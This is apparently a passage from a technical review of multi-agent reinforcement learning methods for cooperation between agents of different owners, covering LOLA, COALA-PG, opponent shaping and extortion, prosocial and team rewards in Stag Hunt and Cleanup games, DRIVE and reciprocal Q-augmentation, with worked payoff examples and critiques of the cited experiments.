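amTFT and Reciprocators both have reciprocity built in, amTFT as a rule and Reciprocators as a reward. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, object that coding reciprocity directly into an agent limits how general the method can be. They wanted selfish agents to discover it.

Ordinary selfish learners rarely learn to cooperate with each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and started every game as though both players had just cooperated. The agents could remember the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the temptation to defect was so low that the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

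Foerster and colleagues blame the learners' assumption that the partner stands still. A naive learner changes its policy parameters θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given the partner's current parameters θ₂. Their method, LOLA, instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂).

Δθ₂ is a naive partner's next learning step, and η is the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁ because the partner learns from its experience with the agent. An agent using LOLA can therefore choose a policy partly for its effect on what the partner learns.

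A small example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the agent always defects after a defection and cooperates with probability r after the partner cooperates. The partner cooperates in a share q of rounds, so the agent cooperates in a share rq. With the payoffs from the first section, the long-run averages are

V₁ = 1 + (3 − r)q and V₂ = 1 + (3r − 1)q.

A naive agent lowers r because it loses a point each time it returns the partner's cooperation. But the partner gains from cooperating more only if r is above 1/3, so a naive agent teaches its partner to defect. LOLA also accounts for how r affects the partner's learning. A higher r makes the partner's next step more cooperative, and each unit increase in q is worth 3 − r to the agent. At r = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the cost of returning cooperation contributes −0.5 to the agent's gradient and the change in the partner's step contributes 8.4η,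 so LOLA raises r if η is above about 0.06.

In 50 training runs with exact gradients, naive learners ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. LOLA also had the highest average return in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against other learning algorithms. In a grid game with a social dilemma, LOLA agents learned to cooperate even when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour.

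### Problems with LOLA

LOLA assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. COLA tries to remove this inconsistency between the assumed partner and the actual one. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, stable opponent shaping, which mixes LOLA with a related method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

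Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LOLA learned tit-for-tat when its policy was a short table of probabilities, but often ended in unconditional defection when a neural network represented the policy in the same game. Even two networks that behaved identically could learn very different policies from a single LOLA update, because the update depends on the networks' parameters as well as their behaviour.

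This is a particular problem when principals keep their agents' parameters private. An agent can estimate its partner's behaviour from observation, but many sets of parameters fit the same behaviour, and LOLA may respond differently to each. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the change in behaviour at each update, rather than the change in parameters. Their version, POLA, learned reciprocity more reliably, but their experiments assumed full knowledge of how the game works.

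### Watching a partner learn

An agent can also learn to influence its partner without calculating the partner's next learning step. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an agent plays a long series of games while a naive partner repeatedly updates its policy. The agent remembers the whole series and trains on its total reward. If a move in an early game makes the partner more cooperative later, the extra reward is credited to that move.

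A naive learner usually updates from a batch of many games, so one move has only a slight effect on the update. The COALA-PG method therefore credits each move with the later rewards from every game in the batch. When Meulemans and colleagues used a standard training rule that ignored the batch, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

The experiments also showed that cooperation depends on who else is in the training group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, which means rewarding cooperation just enough that the partner keeps cooperating. Setting r = 0.4 in the example from the LOLA section produces extortion. A partner that cooperates in every round then averages 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1 point from mutual defection, while the agent averages 3.6. Whatever the partner does, the agent's gain over mutual defection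 is 13 times the partner's.

When two agents that had learned extortion met and continued training, they became cooperative, and the example suggests why. If a partner returns 40% of an agent's cooperation, the agent gives up 1 point with each extra cooperative move and gets back 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average. Each extorter therefore gains by cooperating more, and this remains true as the other becomes more generous.

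Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that such agents cannot watch each other learn within a series of games, so they get no evidence that their behaviour changes the partner's. When the group also included naive learners, playing against them moved the learning-aware agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against one another moved them from extortion to cooperation.

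The pattern was similar in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game where apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river, and each player can temporarily freeze the other. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. After training in a mixed group, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more equally with one another and froze each other less than agents trained by the comparison methods did.

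These results also help explain why LOLA sometimes cooperates and sometimes extorts. With a few look-ahead steps, the partner that LOLA simulates stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent, and the pair cooperates. As the number of steps grows, the simulated partner becomes more like a naive learner, and LOLA learns extortion. Two LOLA agents with many look-ahead steps earned little because each was trying to extort the other. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against a fixed policy learned with 20 look-ahead steps, the policy extorted it.

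### Cooperation from a varied set of partners

In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, a Google team that included several of the same researchers, dropped the special training rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning on 100-round games. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players, whose chances of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round were set at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

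The agents learned to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players, or told each agent whom it was playing, the agents ended up defecting against one another.

This happens because an agent facing an unknown partner has to work out how that partner behaves and adapt within the game. This adaptation is called in-context learning because it uses the history of the current game and leaves the agent's parameters unchanged. An agent that adapts quickly is open to influence, as a naive learner is. Weis and colleagues tested each stage separately. An agent trained only against the fixed players learned to adapt within a game, a new agent trained against that agent learned to extort it, and two such extorters trained together moved towards cooperation.

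In the last stage, pairs of extorters trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point. This did not happen to pairs trained with the team's own method, which uses a predictive model to simulate the next 15 rounds. Both methods led to cooperation in the full mixed setup.

Cooperation between agents with separate principals now depends on how both agents were trained instead of on knowledge of the partner. Somebody has to choose a varied set of training partners, and a principal that trains its agent only against copies of that agent may produce one that defects.

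### What each method must know about the partner

| Method | What it uses about the partner | Source of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Its actions and rewards | A built-in rule |
| Reciprocator | Its actions and rewards | An added reward |
| LOLA | Its policy parameters or an estimate of them, its rewards, and an assumed learning rule | Emerges when looking a few steps ahead |
| COALA-PG | Its observed behaviour across several learning updates | Emerges in mixed training groups |
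| Weis and colleagues' method | Its observed behaviour within one game | Emerges with varied training partners |

The two newest methods require the least information at deployment and, unlike amTFT, never need the partner's rewards. But they shift much of the burden to training. COALA-PG needs many complete learning histories of naive partners. A designer can easily produce these in a simulator but could not ask a rival to supply them.

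### The risk of extortion

An agent that can shape its partner's learning won't necessarily divide the rewards equally. Zhou and colleagues' tournament included Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), a 2022 method that, like COALA-PG, learns from long series of games against learning partners. The table shows the average rewards when each method played a naive learner.

| Method | Its own reward | Naive learner's reward |
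|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |

M-FOS earned more than the −1 that mutual cooperation gives each agent, while its partner did barely better than it would have under mutual defection. The pair scored 1.43 points more in total than two naive learners, and 1.33 of those points went to M-FOS. A principal who looked only at its own agent's score would prefer M-FOS to a Reciprocator here, although the pair's combined reward is lower with M-FOS.

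Extortion may disappear when both sides can do it, but this assumes two principals with similar abilities. In this tournament, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each, which is almost full cooperation, and M-FOS and LOLA earned −1.02 each against each other. The LOLA result is consistent with Foerster and colleagues' finding that more elaborate gradient methods gain nothing by trying to exploit LOLA. For agents with unequal resources, Zhou and colleagues worry that shaping methods will let those with more computing power exploit simpler ones, widening the existing gap.

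Extortion can also leave the victim better off. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners did most of the cleaning but still earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by other methods. Their principals benefit from this, but it does not protect them from an even less generous division.

An agent can defend itself better by refusing some small improvements in its payoff. Extortion works because a naive learner will cooperate for 1.2 points when the alternative is 1. A fixed tit-for-tat player does not adjust its policy this way. If it meets an agent that returns only 40% of its cooperation, the two soon reach mutual defection, where the extorter gets 1 point a round and can do better only by becoming more generous. Reciprocators keep learning but also resist extortion fairly well. Against M-FOS, a Reciprocator averaged −1.06 and M-FOS −0.98, a much smaller gap than the one between M-FOS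 and a naive learner.

In these experiments, M-FOS had the considerable advantage of being able to observe thousands of parallel training runs against its opponents and restart those opponents from the beginning. Zhou and colleagues consider this unrealistic between parties with partly conflicting interests. A rival is unlikely to lend out its agent for such practice. But if the rival uses a publicly available learning algorithm, an extorter might be able to practise against a copy without asking.

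## Training experiments that compare shared and individual reward

An agent that always cooperates does badly against a defector in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In some other games, though, a principal who cares only about its own agent's score can gain by giving the partner's reward some weight in training, even if the partner stays selfish. The standard example is the Stag Hunt, in which two players each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or forage for mushrooms, which each can do alone.

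### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section becomes a Stag Hunt if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator drops from 4 to 2:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Player forages | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does best by matching its partner's choice, so hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria. Both players prefer to hunt together, but selfish learners can still end up foraging. A player who doubts that its partner will hunt has reason to forage, which is safer, and its foraging then makes the partner more doubtful.

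Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, add the partner's reward to the agent's training signal:

U = (1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward.

The weight w is the agent's level of prosociality. A selfish agent has w = 0, and an agent with w = 1/2 has the same incentives as one trained on team reward. At w = 1 the agent ignores its own reward.

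Let h be the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging together and g for hunting alone. A generalized Stag Hunt is a game with h > c ≥ m > g. If the agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is at least as good as foraging when p is at least

p* = ((m − g) − w(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c).

In the table above, p* is 1/2 for a selfish agent, 1/4 for an agent with w = 1/4, and 0 for an agent with equal weights (w = 1/2). The agent with equal weights therefore has no reason to forage, whatever it expects its partner to do.

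The theorem assumes that each player chooses the best reply to its current beliefs, and that each time it sees its partner hunt, it becomes more confident that the partner will hunt again. As either player's w rises, the pair ends up hunting together from a wider range of starting beliefs. Once one player's w reaches (m − g)/(c − g), hunting is at least as good as foraging for that player, whatever its partner does. A selfish partner keeps seeing it hunt and eventually hunts too, because h is greater than c. With the payoffs in the table, the prosocial agent's principal then gets 3 points a round instead of 1.

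The required weight depends on whether a forager benefits when its partner hunts. If foraging gives the same reward whatever the partner does, c equals m and the required weight is 1, so only an agent that ignores its own reward is sure to hunt. The matrix experiments use such a game, in which each agent gets 2 points for hunting together and 1 for foraging. If hunting alone gives −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 3/4, while an agent with equal weights needs a probability of only 3/8. Equal weights therefore make mutual hunting more likely but don't guarantee it.

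Peysakhovich and Lerer tested only w = 0 and w = 1/2. With w above 1/2, an agent may give up more than its partner gains, which lowers their combined reward.

### Networks, grids and Pong

In the matrix experiments, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. In the experiments with five agents, each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours, and the result depended on who was connected to whom. In a star network, where four outer agents each play only with a central one, making just the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted.

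When all five agents played with each other, one prosocial agent had little influence because it was only one of each other agent's four partners. Even if it always hunts, a selfish agent facing a payoff of −2 for hunting alone would need to expect each of its other three partners to hunt with a probability of at least 2/3 for hunting to be worthwhile.

Prosociality also failed in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives the group's lowest effort times a multiplier, minus its own effort. The group does best when everyone chooses 5. Coordination stayed poor even when all the agents were prosocial and the multiplier was high. If everyone chooses 2, a player that raises its effort to 3 loses a point and nobody gains, because the lowest effort is still 2. The group's total reward also falls, so every common level of effort remains an equilibrium when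 agents are trained on the total.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained agents from screen images in three games on a 5×5 grid and in a modified version of Pong. In their Harvest game, a young plant gives 1 point to the player who picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both players. In Escalation, both players get a point each time they step onto a marked square together, and if one player breaks the streak, its partner gets a penalty that grows with the length of the streak. Similarly, in the Pong game, both players get a point whenever either hits the ball.

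Prosocial training generally helped in all four games, even when measured only by the payoff of the agent the designer controls. But making just one agent prosocial did little in the grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag moves towards the nearest player. Early in training, when both players move more or less at random, the chased player usually meets the stag alone, loses points and learns to stay away, even if it is prosocial. When both agents are prosocial, the other player also has a reason to join the hunt, because it loses reward when its partner gets hurt.

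### Why the result does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The theorem requires h to be greater than c, which means a selfish player prefers to hunt when its partner is sure to hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this condition, because c is 4 and h is 3. A weight of 1/4, the minimal transfer from the earlier section, is enough to make an agent cooperate whatever its partner does. But a selfish partner then learns to defect and gets 4 points a round while the agent gets 0.

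Peysakhovich and Lerer themselves warn about this and suggest conditional strategies for social dilemmas. They also think a principal should train a selfish agent for a Stag Hunt if the partner cannot adapt well enough to learn to hunt. The right training signal therefore depends on both the game and the partner. A principal may find it hard to tell which signal to use in a large Markov game, where some parts may resemble a Stag Hunt and others a Prisoner's Dilemma.

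### Who does the work when everyone shares

If every agent in a group trains on shared reward, no selfish agent can exploit the others, but learning can still go wrong. Lazy agents are the best-known example. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant of this problem in which some agents stop working for their own reward and do all the group's unpaid work, regardless of who else is in the group. McKee and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, because a good policy would adapt to a group that already has enough volunteers.

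The experiments used groups of five agents in two games. Cleanup is a larger version of CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game from the previous section. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only near other apples, so a patch is lost for good when an agent takes its last apple.

Each agent's training signal was its own reward minus a penalty for missing a target ratio between the others' average reward and its own. The researchers express the target as an angle. At 0° the target is for the agent to get all the reward, at 45° it is for the others to get as much on average as the agent does, and at 90° it is for the others to get all the reward. In a uniform population all 30 agents had the same target, while in a mixed one the targets varied around an average. The table shows some of the average total rewards.

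| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, 45° on average | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, 75° on average | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The uniform altruists, at 90°, earned high total reward, but a small part of the population received most of it. If the agents had belonged to different principals, many of those principals would have received little.

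McKee and colleagues conclude that agents learn more general policies in mixed populations, but the totals alone are weaker evidence for diversity than they look. The best mixed population in Cleanup had an average target of 75°, and the table has no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, where both kinds exist, mixing made little difference. The 45° result also doesn't show that team reward fails in Cleanup, because the target for these agents is equal rewards rather than a high total, and they can meet it even when nobody gets anything.

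Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tested team reward more directly, in a two-player version of Cleanup where each attempt to clean failed half the time. They ran ten trials with each training signal:

| Training signal | Joint reward per step | Cleaning actions per step | Trials in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
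| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| Fairness-weighted reward | 0.31 | 0.30 | 9 of 10 |

In every trial with the average reward, which gives the same incentives as team reward, one agent did the cleaning and the other took nearly all the apples. On a scale where 0 means that one agent gets everything and 1 means an equal split, these pairs scored 0.06, compared with 0.34 for selfish pairs.

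The fairness-weighted signal is lower when the same total reward is split less equally. In one simple version, an agent takes the square root of each player's reward, averages the two roots and squares the result. An even split of 10 points gives a signal of 5, a split of 8 and 2 gives 4.5, and a split of 10 and 0 gives 2.5.

Unequal cleaning could be free-riding or a sensible division of labour. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which studies groups of five language-model agents in a version of Cleanup, distinguishes the two by checking the team's total cleaning. If fewer agents clean but the total and the rewards do not fall, the agents have probably specialised. If both fall, some of them are probably free-riding. By this test, Wei and colleagues' average-reward agents had divided the labour, since together they cleaned almost as much as the fairness-weighted pairs. But they were less efficient,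 earning about 0.6 apples per cleaning action compared with 1.0 for the fairness-weighted pairs.

This inefficiency means that the average-reward agents had not learned to maximise their own training signal. With perfect learning, training on another signal could not produce a higher total reward than training on the total itself. Training on fairness did produce a higher total here, so it helped the agents learn. The result is therefore evidence about how hard it is to learn from team reward rather than about the incentives that team reward creates.

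### Sharing within teams

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tested a reward scheme between individual and fully shared reward. They divided the agents into teams and gave each agent its team's average reward. The arrangement would be similar if several principals each owned a few agents and trained them on their joint reward.

In Cleanup with six agents, two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six. The single team usually settled on four cleaners and two apple pickers, more cleaning than the group needed. When the six agents were split into smaller teams, they tended to end up with two cleaners and four pickers overall. As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, agents trained on the full total did not get the highest total. One explanation is that an agent's own contribution is easier to detect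 in the average of two or three rewards than in the average of six.

Teams can also exploit each other. With three teams of two, one team could pick apples while the other two did the cleaning. Radke and colleagues report perfect equality for the single team of six, but they measure equality after sharing, when all six rewards are the same by definition. If the six agents had separate principals and no contract to redistribute the apples, the owners of the four cleaners would do considerably worse than the other two owners.

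The same researchers also put 30 agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs the player c and gives its partner b. They calculate that an agent has an incentive to cooperate if its chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, that threshold is 1/3. The formula counts the full cost of helping an outsider, although the training signal spreads that cost over the whole team. Accounting for this lowers the threshold to c/b, or 1/5, which equals the chance of meeting a teammate when there are five teams.

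With five teams and these payoffs, agents learned to cooperate with everyone. This is surprising because the agents knew which team their partner belonged to, whereas both formulas assume they don't. An agent that knows it has met an outsider gains nothing for its team by cooperating in that round. When the benefit was only 2, however, the agents learned to defect against outsiders. Perhaps the policies that cooperated with everyone had generalised from teammates to outsiders, since the partner's team was only a number in the agent's input. Another principal could exploit this by training agents that cooperate only with their own team.

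### Sharing rewards that nobody else can see

Teams with a single owner can pool their rewards easily, but agents with different owners need another way to find out how the others are doing, such as reports from the agents themselves. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DRIVE, in which an agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. With two agents, the sender adds this difference to its training reward and the neighbour subtracts it.

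Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has been exploiting the other from the start. The victim has averaged 0 points, so it replies with 0 − 4 = −4. This reply lowers the defector's training reward from 4 to 0 and raises the victim's from 0 to 4. Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation is dominant once the payoffs are swapped this way.

However, the exchange is complete only after lasting exploitation. If the players have cooperated for a long time, the victim's average is still close to 3, so the first defection earns the defector about 4 + (3 − 4) = 3 points, almost the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

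Because DRIVE uses differences between rewards, its incentives grow and shrink with the payoffs. When Altmann and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, DRIVE agents kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and a 12-player harvesting game, while methods with fixed-size incentives often failed. But DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. Since DRIVE changes only the training signal, a principal can also ignore the protocol and train a defector on the original rewards.

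In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent estimates the reward it would have received in another agent's place. It learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies this model to the other agent's. This requires access to the other agent's observations and actions during training, but not to its rewards or reports of them.

The best of these learners did as well as agents that received the true rewards in both Clean Up and Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever before the others can leave. In Commons Harvest, agents with the true rewards earned the highest total, but almost all of the extra reward went to one agent. More generally, the most productive versions often left one agent with almost nothing. A running record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes helped in Escape Room, where the agents then shared the job of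 pulling the lever.

### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

*Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of perspective-taking with a version of tit-for-tat. Its method, RQA, starts from the agent's own Q-function, Q(s, a, b), which estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes action a in state s while its partner takes action b.

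The agent then swaps the actions to get Q(s, b, a), the value it could expect if it took b and its partner took a. When the players are in symmetrical positions, this is also what the partner can expect from the original pair of actions. For example, an agent that cooperates with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets a reward of 0. It knows from experience that defecting against a cooperator gives a reward of 4, so it can infer that its partner got 4.

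To evaluate an action before the partner has moved, the agent also has to predict what the partner will do. Its opponent model has three learned parts. An encoder keeps a running summary of the game from the states and both players' actions. An inference function turns this summary into a probability distribution and samples a set of numbers from it. These numbers, called the latent variable, represent how the partner is currently behaving. A conjecture function then predicts the partner's action from the state, the latent variable and one of the agent's possible actions.

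The three parts train together on stretches of consecutive moves, so they can learn patterns such as retaliation. The training loss penalises wrong predictions and sudden changes in the latent variable. When both players move at once, the partner cannot react to the agent's current action, so any real responsiveness the model finds must be to earlier moves.

With b̂ as the predicted action, the agent builds two new Q-functions from its own:

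Cooperative: Q(s, a, b) + α_C × Q(s, b̂, a)

Defecting: Q(s, a, b) − α_D × Q(s, b̂, a)

The designer chooses the two weights. If both are 1 and the predictions are correct, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives these values:

| Agent, partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's estimated payoff | Cooperative value | Defecting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
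| Cooperates, defects | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects, defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative values equal the payoffs under team reward, so RQA's cooperative policy is a form of reward sharing that uses an estimate of the partner's reward. The defecting policy is harsher than amTFT's because its objective is to maximise the agent's lead over its partner instead of just the agent's own reward.

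RQA worked in Morri and colleagues' asymmetric games, and they argue that the players' payoffs need not be equal as long as they come in the same order. But payoffs in the same order do not guarantee that RQA reaches the highest total. Suppose the partner's payoffs are a tenth of the agent's. When the agent cooperates, it gives up 1 point and its partner gains only 0.3. The total is highest, at 4, when the agent defects and the partner cooperates. An RQA agent would still value its partner's gain at 3 points and cooperate, reducing the total to 3.3.

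### When RQA punishes

At each step, the agent compares its partner's action with what its own cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place:

δ = expected Q if the partner had followed that policy − Q for the partner's actual action.

Morri and colleagues write δ with the cooperative Q-function, but the estimate of the partner's reward is the same in both terms and cancels. δ therefore measures only how much the agent has lost through the partner's action. After each step, the agent updates a running total, G, to max(0, G + δ). When G exceeds a threshold, the agent follows its defecting policy for K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperation.

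Since G cannot fall below zero, a partner cannot build up credit by cooperating for a long time and then defect many times in a row, as it can with CCC. The rule still allows occasional defections if the cooperative policy is slightly random. If that policy cooperates 95% of the time, a cooperating agent expects 2.85 points a round, so G falls by 0.15 when the partner cooperates and rises by 2.85 when it defects. With a threshold above 2.85, a partner can defect once every 20 rounds without ever being punished.

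RQA fixes the punishment length, K, in advance, whereas amTFT calculates how long a punishment needs to be. K may therefore be too short to offset a large gain from defecting and longer than necessary for a small one.

### Does RQA beat team reward?

Morri and colleagues added RQA to MASAC, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, and first trained pairs of agents that both used only the cooperative policy. They compared these pairs with several other learners, including QMIX, which trains on the team's total reward. The matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2.

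RQA quickly reached and maintained the highest possible total in all three games, while QMIX did not reach it in any of them. Morri and colleagues conclude that RQA can outperform fully cooperative methods that have access to shared rewards.

The Prisoner's Dilemma result is hard to explain as a weakness of team reward. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values into an estimate of the total, with the constraint that raising one agent's value never lowers the total. This constraint prevents it from representing some games accurately, but it can represent this one exactly, because the summed payoffs are 2, 4 and 6 for zero, one and two cooperators, so each cooperator adds 2. Cooperation is therefore the better action for each agent whatever the other does. QMIX's failure must have another cause, such as poor exploration, unsuitable settings or a problem in the implementation.

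QMIX's failure in the Stag Hunt is less surprising. Two hunters get 8 points in total, a hunter and a forager get 2, and two foragers apparently get 4. Hunting therefore raises the total only if the other player also hunts, and QMIX's condition prevents it from representing this dependence.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the total reward is always twice the lower number. This satisfies QMIX's condition but creates the same difficulty as the weak-link game, because a player can raise the total only when its own number is the lower one.

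RQA's cooperative policy is trained on an estimate of the total reward, while QMIX receives the true total, so RQA's advantage over QMIX probably comes from the learning algorithm. A fairer test would compare MASAC plus RQA with MASAC trained on the true total. The self-play comparison also used only five random seeds per method. For each game, Morri and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest joint reward, so a designer who followed their procedure would still need to know the partner's rewards.

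RQA may also need access to the partner's policy, although the paper says it doesn't. The punishment rule uses the agent's own cooperative policy as a substitute, but the formula for updating the agent's policy averages the Q-function over the partner's actions, weighted by the partner's actual policy. A simulator can supply that policy in self-play, but a rival organisation probably would not share it. The agent could use its opponent model's predictions instead, but the printed formula does not.

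In CleanUp-Lite, RQA again had the highest total reward. QMIX also did well, but one of its two agents got much more than the other, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment. This imbalance would not matter if both agents had the same owner. RQA agents divided the reward almost equally, as did independent learners that trained only on their own reward. The independent learners also matched QMIX's total, so training on the team's total brought no visible benefit in this game.

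### RQA against a selfish learner

Morri and colleagues tested what happens when only one principal uses RQA by pairing an RQA agent with one that used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise its own reward. In their first test, the RQA agent always followed its cooperative policy. The table shows the average rewards at the end of training.

| Game | Cooperative RQA agent | PPO agent |
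|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 |

These results agree well with the theory of the Stag Hunt. If the RQA agent always cooperated, the payoffs imply that PPO cooperated only about 23% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hunted about 78% of the time in the Stag Hunt. In the Traveler's Dilemma, PPO named the lower number in about 90% of rounds.

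Allowing the RQA agent to punish changed the results greatly. Morri and colleagues tested two versions of this agent. One was frozen, with both of its policies trained beforehand in self-play, and the other learned both policies while playing against a PPO agent. The table gives the two players' joint reward.

| Game | Highest possible | PPO with PPO | Frozen RQA with PPO | Learning RQA with PPO |
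|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The two agents can total 5.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if both almost always cooperate, so each must have earned about 3 points a round. The RQA agent's principal therefore gets roughly four times as much as it would if the agent cooperated unconditionally. amTFT had a similar effect on learners in Coins, but its designers had trained both policies beforehand.

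Morri and colleagues call PPO the most challenging partner because PPO pairs had the lowest totals in self-play. Those low totals don't necessarily mean that PPO is hard for a different agent to influence, since reciprocity works best on selfish learners that respond to rewards and punishments. Morri and colleagues did not test RQA against M-FOS or any other method designed to shape its partner, so RQA's resistance to extortion is unknown.

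Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite. Two PPO agents had a joint reward of 14 ± 5. When a PPO agent was paired with an RQA agent, the joint reward was 18 ± 5 if the RQA agent always cooperated and 16 ± 2 if it could punish. With five runs each and wide error bars, these results don't establish which version is better. The joint reward also doesn't show how much the RQA agent received, which is what its principal would most want to know.

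The punishing agent got the PPO agent to clean somewhat more, but it tried to freeze its partner about twice as often as the unconditional cooperator did. A frozen partner cannot clean the river, so punishing it reduces the supply of apples for both players. Morri and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn when to punish and for how long, instead of following a fixed rule.

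## Experiments with more than two agents

### The attribution problem

With two players, withdrawing cooperation hurts only the partner who defected. In a group that shares a resource, it hurts everyone.

Suppose five players share a public good. A player who contributes gives up 3 points, and every player, including the contributor, receives 1 point. Each contribution therefore leaves the contributor 2 points worse off and the group 2 points better off. If all five contribute, each gets 2 points a round, and if nobody does, each gets nothing. Now suppose one player stops contributing and a second player, who reciprocates, stops in response. The other three always contribute.

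| | Defector | Reciprocator | Each cooperator | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| One player defects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The reciprocator withdraws too | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

When the reciprocator stops contributing, the defector and each of the three cooperators lose 1 point, so three-quarters of the harm falls on the cooperators. The defector still gets 3 points, compared with 2 when everyone contributes, so the withdrawal doesn't deter it. The reciprocator gains 2 points by withdrawing, which makes its punishment look the same as free-riding.

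The threat would work if at least three of the other four players withdrew together, because the defector would then get at most 1 point. But then a single accidental defection would end nearly all contributions.

In groups of more than two, a reciprocator has to work out who caused a loss and respond in a way that affects only that player. This attribution problem gets worse as groups grow. In a group of thirty, when a reciprocator withdraws cooperation, the defector bears only 1/29 of the harm to the other players.

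An agent must see what each player contributes to punish the right one, since the total doesn't show who is responsible. It also needs an action that affects one player at a time, such as a fine. In this example, a fine of more than 2 points would deter the defector and take nothing from the cooperators. Other reciprocators must also be able to tell a punishment from a new defection, or they will punish the punisher.

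Even when agents can see everyone's actions, they may not be able to tell who is at fault. In Cleanup, an agent picking apples might be free-riding or doing its share. Eccles and colleagues point out that training on the total reward may not determine which agents should clean, and they give this as one reason amTFT is hard to use in groups.

Team reward avoids the attribution problem. Each contribution raises the total by 2 points whatever the others do, so an agent trained on the total does not need to identify or punish anyone. The agent must still solve the credit assignment problem by detecting the effect of its own action on a total that depends on everybody. If the other four players each contribute at random half the time, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as much as the agent's own contribution adds. With 100 other players, the standard deviation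 is five times the agent's own effect, and the agent needs about 25 times as many rounds to estimate that effect equally well. Poor credit assignment also helps to explain the lazy agents that sometimes appear under shared reward. However, an owner can address credit assignment in a simulator during training, while a reciprocator still faces the attribution problem after deployment.

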